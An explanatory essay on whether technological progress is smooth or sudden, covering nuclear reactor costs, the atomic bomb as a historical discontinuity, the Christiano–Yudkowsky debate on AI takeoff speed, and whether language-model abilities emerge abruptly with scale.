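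Koomey and colleagues also argue that the early cost declines in the dataset come largely from small demonstration reactors that had little in common with later ones. In the modern era, South Korea is the only one of the seven countries with a decline, and its figures come from the utility that builds the reactors and have not been independently audited. In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues point out that the paper behind the dataset gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 or 28 in different places, although only 24 existed in 2014. Some of the reported costs may therefore be estimates for unfinished plants.

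Gilbert and colleagues add that over 97% of 180 reactors in another dataset went over budget. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar facilities. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics were confusing the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimated and final costs. They have a point, since an industry that sets very optimistic budgets can exceed them on every project even as its actual costs fall.

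Researchers also dispute the size of the French increase. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) used figures that France's national audit office released in 2012 and concluded that earlier studies had exaggerated the rise. Koomey and colleagues, including Grubler, complain that the auditors arbitrarily left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Adding these costs back would raise the total by about 14%, but would barely affect the trend unless most of them belonged to the later reactors. Both sides agree that French reactors became more expensive.

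If the Korean and Chinese figures are roughly right, rising costs are not inevitable. Korea's latest reactors cost 40% to 50% less than its first, but that is a drop of only about 12% for each doubling of the number of reactors, less than half the rate for solar panels.

### Why construction became more expensive

To find out why American plants had become more expensive, Eash-Gates and colleagues first compared the costs in 1976 and 1987 of a plant with the same Westinghouse reactor design, broken down into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72% of the increase. The other 28% came from the materials, equipment and labour that went into the plant itself.

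The government database behind these figures lists several reasons for the growth in indirect costs, including many new safety rules, constantly changing designs, rework and low morale, but doesn't show how much each contributed. Pielke cites a count of American regulatory guides for nuclear plants, which grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. New requirements often applied to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

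Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, in more detail. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Until 1987 the design stayed the same, and the cost rose mainly because labour productivity fell. The amount of steel installed per worker-hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by 50%. Productivity also fell in American construction as a whole, but five to six times more slowly. Interviews with workers suggested they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing materials and tools, overcrowded work areas and clashes between crews.

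About 80% of the increase came after 1987. During that period, Westinghouse introduced a new design, the AP1000, which uses natural air flow for emergency cooling. This requires a gap between the steel shell and the concrete around it, so each layer has to support itself, and the steel became five times as thick. This was the largest single cause of the increase in that period. Productivity also stayed low. At Vogtle and an abandoned project in South Carolina, workers installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume.

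For the whole period from 1976 to 2017, Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute the rise in the containment building's cost to three kinds of activity:

| Cause | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Research and development, including redesigns and new quality-assurance procedures | 30% |
| Safety inspections and other safety work that interrupted construction | 30% |
| Other declines in performance on site, such as poor supply management and low morale | 40% |

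The share for research and development is a net figure, because the new design also allowed cheaper steel and faster installation of the shell. Safety probably accounts for more than the 30% in the second row, since it was one of the aims of the redesign. The split also relies on judgement, because the data show that work slowed down but not why, and late deliveries can slow work as much as inspections can. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so these shares may not hold for the rest of the plant.

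### Learning within a design

Building the same reactor repeatedly did not make it cheaper in the United States. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. But plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways, and the rules changed while companies were building them. In France, where EDF controlled both design and construction, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that experience reduced costs among reactors of the same size and type.

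This is compatible with an overall rise in French costs. Suppose a utility builds 64 reactors, and each doubling of the number built to a given design cuts the cost by 20%. With a single design, the 64th reactor costs 26% as much as the first. If the utility instead builds eight reactors to each of eight successive designs, the last reactor of each design costs 51% as much as the first of that design. If each new design also starts out 25% more expensive than the previous one did, the 64th reactor costs 2.4 times as much as the first, even though the builders learned from every design.

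Grubler's account of the French programme is similar. EDF moved to larger reactors, hoping for economies of scale, but more complex sites and longer construction times cancelled the savings. The industry also replaced American components with French ones, and the last four reactors had an entirely new French design. Grubler thinks safety improvements played only a small part in the cost increases, which differs from the American findings.

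### Small units, standard units and many units

Size might explain the difference, since reactors are among the largest energy technologies and solar panels among the smallest. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies with unit costs ranging from tens of dollars to billions. Those with smaller units tended to get cheaper faster and spread faster, but unit cost accounted for only about 22% of the variation in how long a technology took to go from 1% to 50% of its market.

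Companies also build small technologies in large numbers. The IEA's *Accelerating clean energy innovation means tailoring R&D policy to technology scale* describes a scenario for meeting climate goals in which only tens of the largest units are built each year, compared with up to a billion of the smallest. A gigawatt of capacity takes one large reactor or 2.5 million solar panels of 400 watts. If every doubling of the number of units cut costs by 20%, whatever their size, the first gigawatt of panels would include 21 doublings and bring the cost down to about 1% of its starting level, while the first gigawatt of reactors would include none. The number of units alone could therefore make a huge difference to total progress, even if size had no separate effect.

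A shortage of repetitions can't so easily explain a difference in progress ratios, which already measure the change in cost per doubling. But these ratios usually count doublings of capacity, and Wilson and colleagues point out that this mixes the effects of larger units with those of experience. If a utility with ten 500-megawatt reactors builds five 1,000-megawatt ones, it doubles its capacity but has built only 50% more reactors. Still, a shortage of repetitions would only slow learning, and American costs rose, so there must be some further cause, such as changing requirements.

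Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, propose that the complexity of a technology's design and how much it needs customising for each site also affect how quickly it improves. They reviewed published learning rates for 12 low-carbon technologies and sorted the technologies by these two characteristics. In Roberts's interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt judged complexity much as McNerney and colleagues do, by how many other parts have to change when one part does. A phone can take a larger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but longer blades alone can destroy a wind turbine. Solar panels, which improve quickly, are simple and standardised, while nuclear plants are complex and customised.

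Building insulation helps to separate the effect of size from that of customisation. Insulating an existing house is a small job that builders have done many times, but the work depends on the house, the climate and the owner's preferences. Malhotra and Schmidt put it among the technologies they expect to improve slowly, so in their view small size and large numbers are not enough if each unit is different. The evidence is only suggestive, because they sorted just 12 technologies and relied partly on judgement. They call for more systematic ways to measure both characteristics.

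The Breakthrough Institute's *Apples to Apples to Atoms* objects to comparing solar panels with nuclear plants, because the cost of generating electricity matters more than the cost of a panel. The cost of a panel covers one factory-made component, while the cost of a nuclear plant includes all the work on site. Solar electricity has become cheaper more slowly than panels have, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between solar and nuclear power. The comparison still supports the idea that standardised factory products improve faster than construction projects.

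Small size probably helps mainly because it makes repetition cheap and quick. A panel factory can test a change within days and apply it to millions of panels, whereas a reactor builder may wait years to try an improvement on the next plant, and by then the design or the rules may have changed. France had a skilled, centralised industry and spent about $97 billion in 2008 dollars on building its reactors, but this did not lower costs because builders repeated each design only a few times before moving to the next.

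## Nuclear weapons and other historical jumps

Fission weapons were one of the largest jumps in the history of technology. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from a rating of roughly 0.5 to 2. Fat Man, the bomb that American forces dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, had a rating of around 4,500, based on the weight of the whole bomb.

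Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, and the previous two doublings had taken a millennium. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on an exponential trend. The other trends the researchers tried all gave more than 3,000 years.

### Criticality

A neutron that hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom can split it, which releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the material, other atoms absorb some without splitting, and the rest cause further fissions. The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is the multiplication factor, $k$. One initial fission leads to $k^n$ fissions in the $n$th generation after it. If $k$ is below one, the chain dies out, and the total is

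$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k},$$

which is 10 fissions for $k = 0.9$ and 1,000 for $k = 0.999$. If $k$ is above one, each generation is larger than the last, and the reaction grows until something stops it. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves 0.00005 fissions for each initial one, and a factor of 1.001 leaves about 22,000. The dividing point, $k = 1$, is called criticality. Neutrons escape through the surface, so a larger lump of material loses a smaller share of them, and the smallest lump that reaches $k = 1$ is the critical mass.

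Although the threshold is sharp, physicists can predict when a material will reach it. With a steady source of neutrons, the neutron count in the material is proportional to $1/(1-k)$, so its reciprocal shrinks to zero as $k$ approaches one. The team that built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, used such measurements to work out when it would go critical. Reactor operators cross the threshold safely at every start-up by keeping $k$ so close to one that the power takes seconds or minutes to double. In a bomb, $k$ is well above one and a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second. At $k = 2$, eighty generations turn one fission into $10^{24}$ in less than a millionth of a second.

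### Why there were no feeble atomic bombs

AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and less to the chain reaction. Completely splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about 17 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT. Fat Man released only about 1/4,000 of the energy that its weight in uranium could have released, but it was still thousands of times more powerful than any chemical bomb of the same weight.

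A large gap in potential does not always cause a jump, because the first version of a technology may use very little of its potential. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines, but the first record-breaking jet cars were only slightly faster than their rivals. As jet cars improved, the annual rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) argues that atomic bombs could not start out weak. Below the critical mass there is no nuclear explosion, so even centuries of small research budgets would have produced no bombs and then, at some point, very powerful ones.

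As one reader objected, weak nuclear weapons are possible, so criticality sets no firm minimum on a bomb's total energy. The United States later built one, the Davy Crockett, with the force of about ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only a few tens of kilograms, so per kilogram it was still hundreds of times as powerful as TNT. The cost of fissile material probably also contributed to the jump. Engineers normally learn from crude prototypes. The first laser, for example, was cheap to build and had little practical use. But uranium and plutonium were too scarce in 1945 for anyone to use them in a device that would be useless as a weapon.

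### Power per dollar

The jump disappears if the measure is cost per unit of explosive energy. AI Impacts gives these estimates, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, at 1920 prices | $5,600 |
| TNT, at 1920 prices | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |

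These figures are rough. The cost of building one more bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral asking the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, what the bomb had cost. The figures for conventional explosives cover only the explosive material, not the casing and fuse, which makes atomic bombs look more expensive by comparison than they were. Even so, the first atomic bombs were clearly not thousands of times cheaper per unit of energy, and they may have been more expensive. American plans from 2013 imply a cost of about $400 per ton for modern weapons, so the cost did fall a lot, but over decades.

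Military planners wanted destruction, and energy is only a stand-in for that. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, compares the cost per death of atomic bombing with that of firebombing cities. Including development, atomic bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war and around a tenth as much by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs. On this measure, atomic weapons overtook conventional ones within about five years, which is very fast but not instantaneous. Christiano also guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive. Several commenters pointed out that the United States had such a lead over the Soviet Union, from July 1945 to August 1949, but had few bombs for most of that time and only slow aircraft to deliver them.

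Measures that people care about may progress more smoothly because people look hard for small improvements to them. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers the atomic bomb some evidence for this, since militaries care more about cost than about weight. The bomb doesn't fit another possible explanation, that people start a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile and so only slightly better than the alternatives, because nobody had considered building one and decided to wait. Physicists mostly came to think it possible only around 1939, and within a few years the United States was spending a sizeable share of its national income on it. Grace adds that cost could have jumped on a broader measure, since one aircraft now did the work of a fleet.

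### Ten large jumps

The atomic bomb is one of ten events in AI Impacts' survey that brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend. The survey covers 37 or 38 trends, depending on the count, in about 21 areas of technology. Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear discontinuities: five were clear breaks of 10 to 100 years of progress, and 48 occurred in trends so short, noisy or irregular that a surprising value meant little.

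The researchers collected possible jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, to whom they offered a bounty, and then looked for measures with historical data. The trends are therefore not a random sample. The table lists the ten events and the causes Grace considers plausible.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of rapid pyramid building |
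| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First and second transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 and 1,335 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
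| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | New design theory and a very busy crossing |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | New source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | New class of materials |

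Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But aircraft could not cross until they had a range of about 1,600 miles. By then, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as liners, so sixteen years of gradual gains in speed appeared in the transatlantic record all at once.

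Missiles caused a similar jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out very fast to reach a distant target. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, and the previous record, set by an aircraft in 1945, was 288 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this. In both cases, the jump was surprising only to people who tracked the Atlantic record and not the range of aircraft or rockets.

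Other jumps had little to do with new technical ability. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its shells were small. Such a gun may have been possible for years before anyone wanted one. The steamship *Great Eastern* lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The pyramids held the height record for structures for nearly four thousand years. A jump in a measure may just reflect someone trying to maximise it when few people had tried before.

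The telegraph's jump depends on the length of the message. The first cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. The cable failed after a few weeks, leaving ships as the fastest option again, so the second cable also produced a jump.

As these examples suggest, the survey found more jumps in some kinds of measure than in others. Measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend on average, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. None of the six trends that came close to measuring a product's main purpose had a large discontinuity. The highest rating of any chess program never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Discontinuities also tended to come at the start of faster growth. In 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least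 one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇, for example, the record temperature for superconduction rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress soon afterwards.

The survey's eight measures of basic physics were not especially jumpy, even though they should depend on few components. This result fits less well with the idea that progress is smoother when many components contribute.

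### How common are jumps?

About 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' survey had at least one large, clear discontinuity. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this figure as a loose upper bound for technologies in general.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid that bias. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big" (24% of the sample). To compare this with AI Impacts' results, he assumed that about a third of the 12 would pass its tests for a large and robust jump, leaving four technologies, or 8%. That assumption has a little support, because AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies, nearly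 all of which Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump, and had found large, robust discontinuities in three.

The 8% and the 32% are compatible, since the first describes a fairly arbitrary list and the second a list of suspected jumps. But Sempere's list mixes broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow products, such as condoms. A broad field has many measures that could jump, so it is more likely to contain a jump somewhere. His verdicts also rest on personal judgement, while AI Impacts needed enough data to fit a trend. Sempere and AI Impacts disagree about the printing press, which Sempere counts as a big discontinuity. Book prices did fall sharply after its invention, but AI Impacts notes that a similar fall had happened not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment.

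Sood and Tellis, two marketing professors who study competing technologies, found that progress is normally uneven. In their data, performance often stays flat for years and then rises quickly. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for almost twenty years while arc-discharge lamps overtook them, then improved enough to regain the lead. Large discontinuities can still be rare, because AI Impacts' method gives a technology no score for catching up with the leader, and most ordinary product improvements are far too small to equal a century of progress.

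The chance of seeing a jump also depends on how many trends one watches and for how long. AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities at a rate of about 0.1% per year in each of its trends, some of which go back thousands of years. At that rate, a single trend has a 1% chance of a discontinuity in a decade, but 50 independent trends have about a 40% chance of at least one in that time. The true rate could be lower, because of how the researchers chose the trends, or higher in a period of rapid invention. There is no single rate at which technology jumps, and a forecast for AI has to rest partly on reasons why AI would resemble the jumpy cases or the smooth ones.

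### Is there a critical point for AI?

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree about this. They argued about it at length in an online conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), which began with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being one useful technology among many to transforming the world.

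Christiano expects gradual progress because AI is valuable. When many people work on something valuable, they find the easy improvements early, and no single group can get far ahead of the others in one step. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will have had good reason to build a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

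Christiano imagines AI doubling the overall speed of AI research, then doubling it again six months later and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into a year. But he doesn't expect any system along the way to do something its predecessor could not do at all.

Yudkowsky replies that a small change in a design can have an enormous effect, as in nuclear criticality. A chain reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.999 dies out, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows exponentially. An AI that improves AI designs might pass a similar threshold. Below it, each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, and progress still depends on people. Above it, each improvement leads to more than one, so progress sustains itself. If so, a slightly worse AI may well exist perhaps only a month or an hour earlier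 without having anything like the same effect.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. He argues that abilities can change abruptly when nobody is optimising them, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness. Yudkowsky accepts this difference but thinks it misses the point. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear reactors, so he thinks a small change in design can produce abilities that broad.

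Christiano accepts that the atomic bomb was a jump. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he says the arguments for a jump are much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. There are only a few kinds of energy, with a vast gap between chemical and nuclear, and making a nuclear bomb weaker does not make it cheaper. His view therefore makes no strong prediction about nuclear weapons, but it does make one about AI unless someone can point to a similar gap there.

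The physics of criticality is also compatible with both their views. If each generation multiplies a reaction by 1.001, the reaction doubles in about 700 generations. That takes seven millionths of a second in a bomb, where a generation lasts ten billionths of a second, but 58 years if a "generation" is a month-long round of AI research. Passing the critical point is therefore abrupt only if the rounds are very short or the factor quickly rises far above one. Yudkowsky thinks both are likely, because an AI could think thousands of times faster than a person and run on a hundred times more hardware as soon as its developers saw that it worked. Christiano replies that AI would overtake human researchers when its own progress was about as fast as theirs, with a doubling time of perhaps a year, before it could double its abilities in ten seconds. This seems to be their central disagreement, and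 examples from the history of technology can't settle it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how well investors can see what is coming. Yudkowsky argues that important inventions often start as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aircraft did, so one group could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano agrees that this happens, but thinks it becomes rarer as investment grows. Yudkowsky also considers AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat top Go players in 2016, a break in the trend. Christiano thinks it amounted to only a few years of progress, made when a large laboratory entered a field of lone programmers, and that jumps of this kind also become rarer as investment grows.

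The weakness in Christiano's argument is that a "field" has no natural boundary. Flight was fairly crowded in 1903 if one counts balloons and airships, but few people were working on powered aeroplanes. Yudkowsky selected his examples, much as AI Impacts selected its trends, so they show only that such jumps are possible. The survey results somewhat favour Christiano, since large jumps were rare in measures of what people actually wanted. But in a later discussion he gave about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and a 10% to 20% chance of something as extreme as Yudkowsky's scenario.

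### Observations that would tell the views apart

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* describes the crux of the disagreement as whether most improvement will come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems on much steeper curves. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed several possible bets to find an observation that would distinguish the two views.

Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, was new in 2021. Christiano expected its income to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually, while Yudkowsky thought large leaps or stagnation were also quite possible. They also discussed whether AI would pass slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks, as Christiano expected, or go quickly from much worse than people to much better. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the quality of chess programs over time, and whether the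 arrival of neural networks produced a noticeable jump.

World output is a limited test of how smoothly AI improves. Christiano thought it was very likely to grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted this, mainly because he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep even very capable AI from affecting the economy much. Output could therefore stay flat while AI improved rapidly.

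The most direct evidence would be how much AI speeds up AI research, measured by results rather than by how much researchers use it. Christiano expects a series of systems that speed it up by a little, then by half, then twofold. If one system instead raised the speedup from almost nothing to tenfold, despite heavy investment in its predecessors, that would be strong evidence against his view. A gradual rise would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's, because a reaction with $k$ slightly below one also responds smoothly as $k$ increases. Yudkowsky said that most of the evidence proving him right might come only shortly before the end of the world. Christiano complained that a theory compatible with almost anything until then should get no credit for predicting what happens in the meantime.

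## Language-model skills that appear suddenly while overall error falls smoothly

Language models progress both smoothly and in jumps. Their average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve as they get larger, but a particular skill, such as three-digit addition, can be absent from one model and present in a larger one. A dangerous skill might appear the same way, so researchers have tried to find out whether the jumps are real and whether they are predictable.

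### Scaling laws

In the main phase of its training, called pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its *loss* on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 90% gives 0.11. *Scaling laws* describe how the average loss falls as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the computing power. All three relations are power laws. For the number of parameters $N$,

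$$L(N) \propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier estimate of 0.076 for $\alpha$ and reports a measurement of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open-weight models. Each doubling of the parameters therefore cuts the loss by 5% to 6%. The learning curve of solar panels follows the same formula, but its progress ratio is 0.74 instead of about 0.95. Individual models can miss the curve, as the largest Pythia model in the study did, but the overall trend is very regular. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that loss curves span more than seven orders of magnitude.

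A developer can therefore estimate a model's loss before training it. It is much harder to predict which tasks a model with that loss will be able to do.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training used about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations (13 billion parameters), and then did far better. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

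Experts sometimes misjudged what a model would need to gain a skill. One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

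Wei and colleagues saw that the scoring might partly explain the jumps. If an answer counts only when every character is right, a model can improve for a long time while still scoring zero. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling in models whose scores were near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, and because the loss did not show at what model size a jump would occur.

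### How scoring turns steady gains into jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made the case that scoring explains most of the jumps. If an answer has $n$ tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability

$$p^n.$$

The same formula applies to a task with $n$ steps. If a task has 32 steps and the model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task 3% of the time. With 97% success per step it completes the task 38% of the time, and with 99% it does so 72% of the time. A person who saw only the final results would think the ability had arrived suddenly, although the model had already been fairly good at every step.

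The speed of the jump depends on how fast the error per step falls. When that error $\varepsilon$ is small, the chance of completing an $n$-step task is roughly $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, so raising it from 10% to 90% requires cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of about 22, which takes about four and a half halvings. Longer tasks become feasible later, but their rise takes the same number of halvings. If the error per step halves every year, the rise takes about four and a half years. If it halves every four months, the rise takes about a year and a half.

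Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that small models whose accuracy had looked like zero were slightly better than chance. A hundred questions are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

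They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests and the source of many of the claimed examples. Of its 39 preferred scoring rules, at most five produced any jumps. More than 92% of the jumps that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand occurred under two rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the option the model rates most likely is correct. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

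Gaps between model sizes make the curves look even steeper. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to only four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A gradual improvement across such a gap could look like a jump.

### When complete success is what matters

A graded measure makes it easier to see an ability coming, but it can misrepresent what a model can do. A translation with one wrong word in 32 is still useful, but a proof with one false step is invalid, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Many dangerous tasks also require every step to succeed, such as a cyberattack that has to get through every stage of a network. If the harm comes only at the last step, the jump in complete successes is a real jump in danger, even though the skills behind it improved smoothly. A tester who wants early warning should therefore record both the success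 rate at each step and the rate of complete success.

The formula $p^n$ is only a rough guide to either, because it assumes that the steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of an answer are not independent, although the formula matched their results reasonably well. For longer tasks, it can fail in at least three ways.

Failures can be concentrated in certain attempts. If a model gets every step right in 90% of its attempts and every step wrong in the rest, its success rate per step is 90%, but it completes the task 90% of the time instead of the 3% expected if errors were independent. METR's data on time horizons suggest that something like this is common, since an AI's runs at a given task usually all succeed or all fail.

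An agent can also catch and repair its mistakes. If it has a 10% chance of an error at each step but repairs two-thirds of its errors, its effective success rate is 96.7% per step, and it completes 34% of 32-step tasks. Learning to check its work can improve its results about tenfold without making it better at the individual steps.

Finally, some steps are harder than others. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at 31 steps and 5% of the time at the remaining one completes the task in about 4% of attempts, almost the same as a model that succeeds 90% of the time at every step. If the first model's success rate on the hard step rises to 95%, it completes the task in about 70% of attempts, even though its average success rate per step rises only from about 96% to 99%. Tests of autonomous replication therefore often score each step separately.

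### Smoother scores are not always predictable

A score that changes without jumps can still be hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of models. For each question, they measured the correlation between a model's score and the computing power used to train it. When the score was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in a typical benchmark. When the score instead compared that probability with those of the other answer options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of the questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

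A model's choices are hard to predict from its loss because it can give the right answer more probability and still choose a wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and a wrong answer 10%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 40%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. Predicting its choice therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too. The Brier score also depends on those probabilities, and it was about as hard to predict as the probabilities used to calculate it. This qualifies the earlier result, in which switching to the Brier score made the jumps disappear.

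*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed results on 46 tasks and found that performance followed the loss in a simple, predictable way on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it jumped, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. Some of this irregularity came from how researchers ran the tests. One benchmark of common-sense questions showed an up-and-down pattern in one study and a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. Another seemed to have no trend only because the models in one study were too similar. Averages over dozens of benchmarks tend to be more regular than results on single benchmarks, but an evaluator looking for one dangerous skill can't rely on an average.

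### A smooth total made of sudden skills

Scoring also has trouble accounting for every jump. Raising a model's accuracy from 90% to 99% per step means cutting its error tenfold. If the loss on those steps fell only as fast as the average loss, with an exponent of 0.076, a tenfold cut would take about 14 trillion times as many parameters, far beyond any realistic increase in size. On tasks where models do improve that fast, the loss must be falling much faster than it does on average text.

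The *quantization model* of Michaud and colleagues explains how this can happen while the average stays smooth. It assumes that what a language model learns consists of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which it either has or lacks. Some are useful for a large share of all text and others very rarely, and models learn the most useful ones first. If the $k$th most useful skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and lacking any skill costs the same on each token that needs it, the avoidable loss of a model with the first $n$ skills is proportional to

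$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to $N$, which gives the scaling law. The formula also implies that learning the $n$th skill removes about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining avoidable loss. With $\alpha = 0.083$, the 100th skill removes less than 0.1% of it. A model could therefore go from lacking a skill to fully having it without visibly changing the total loss. The same averaging makes the cost of a solar panel change smoothly even though its many components improve at random times.

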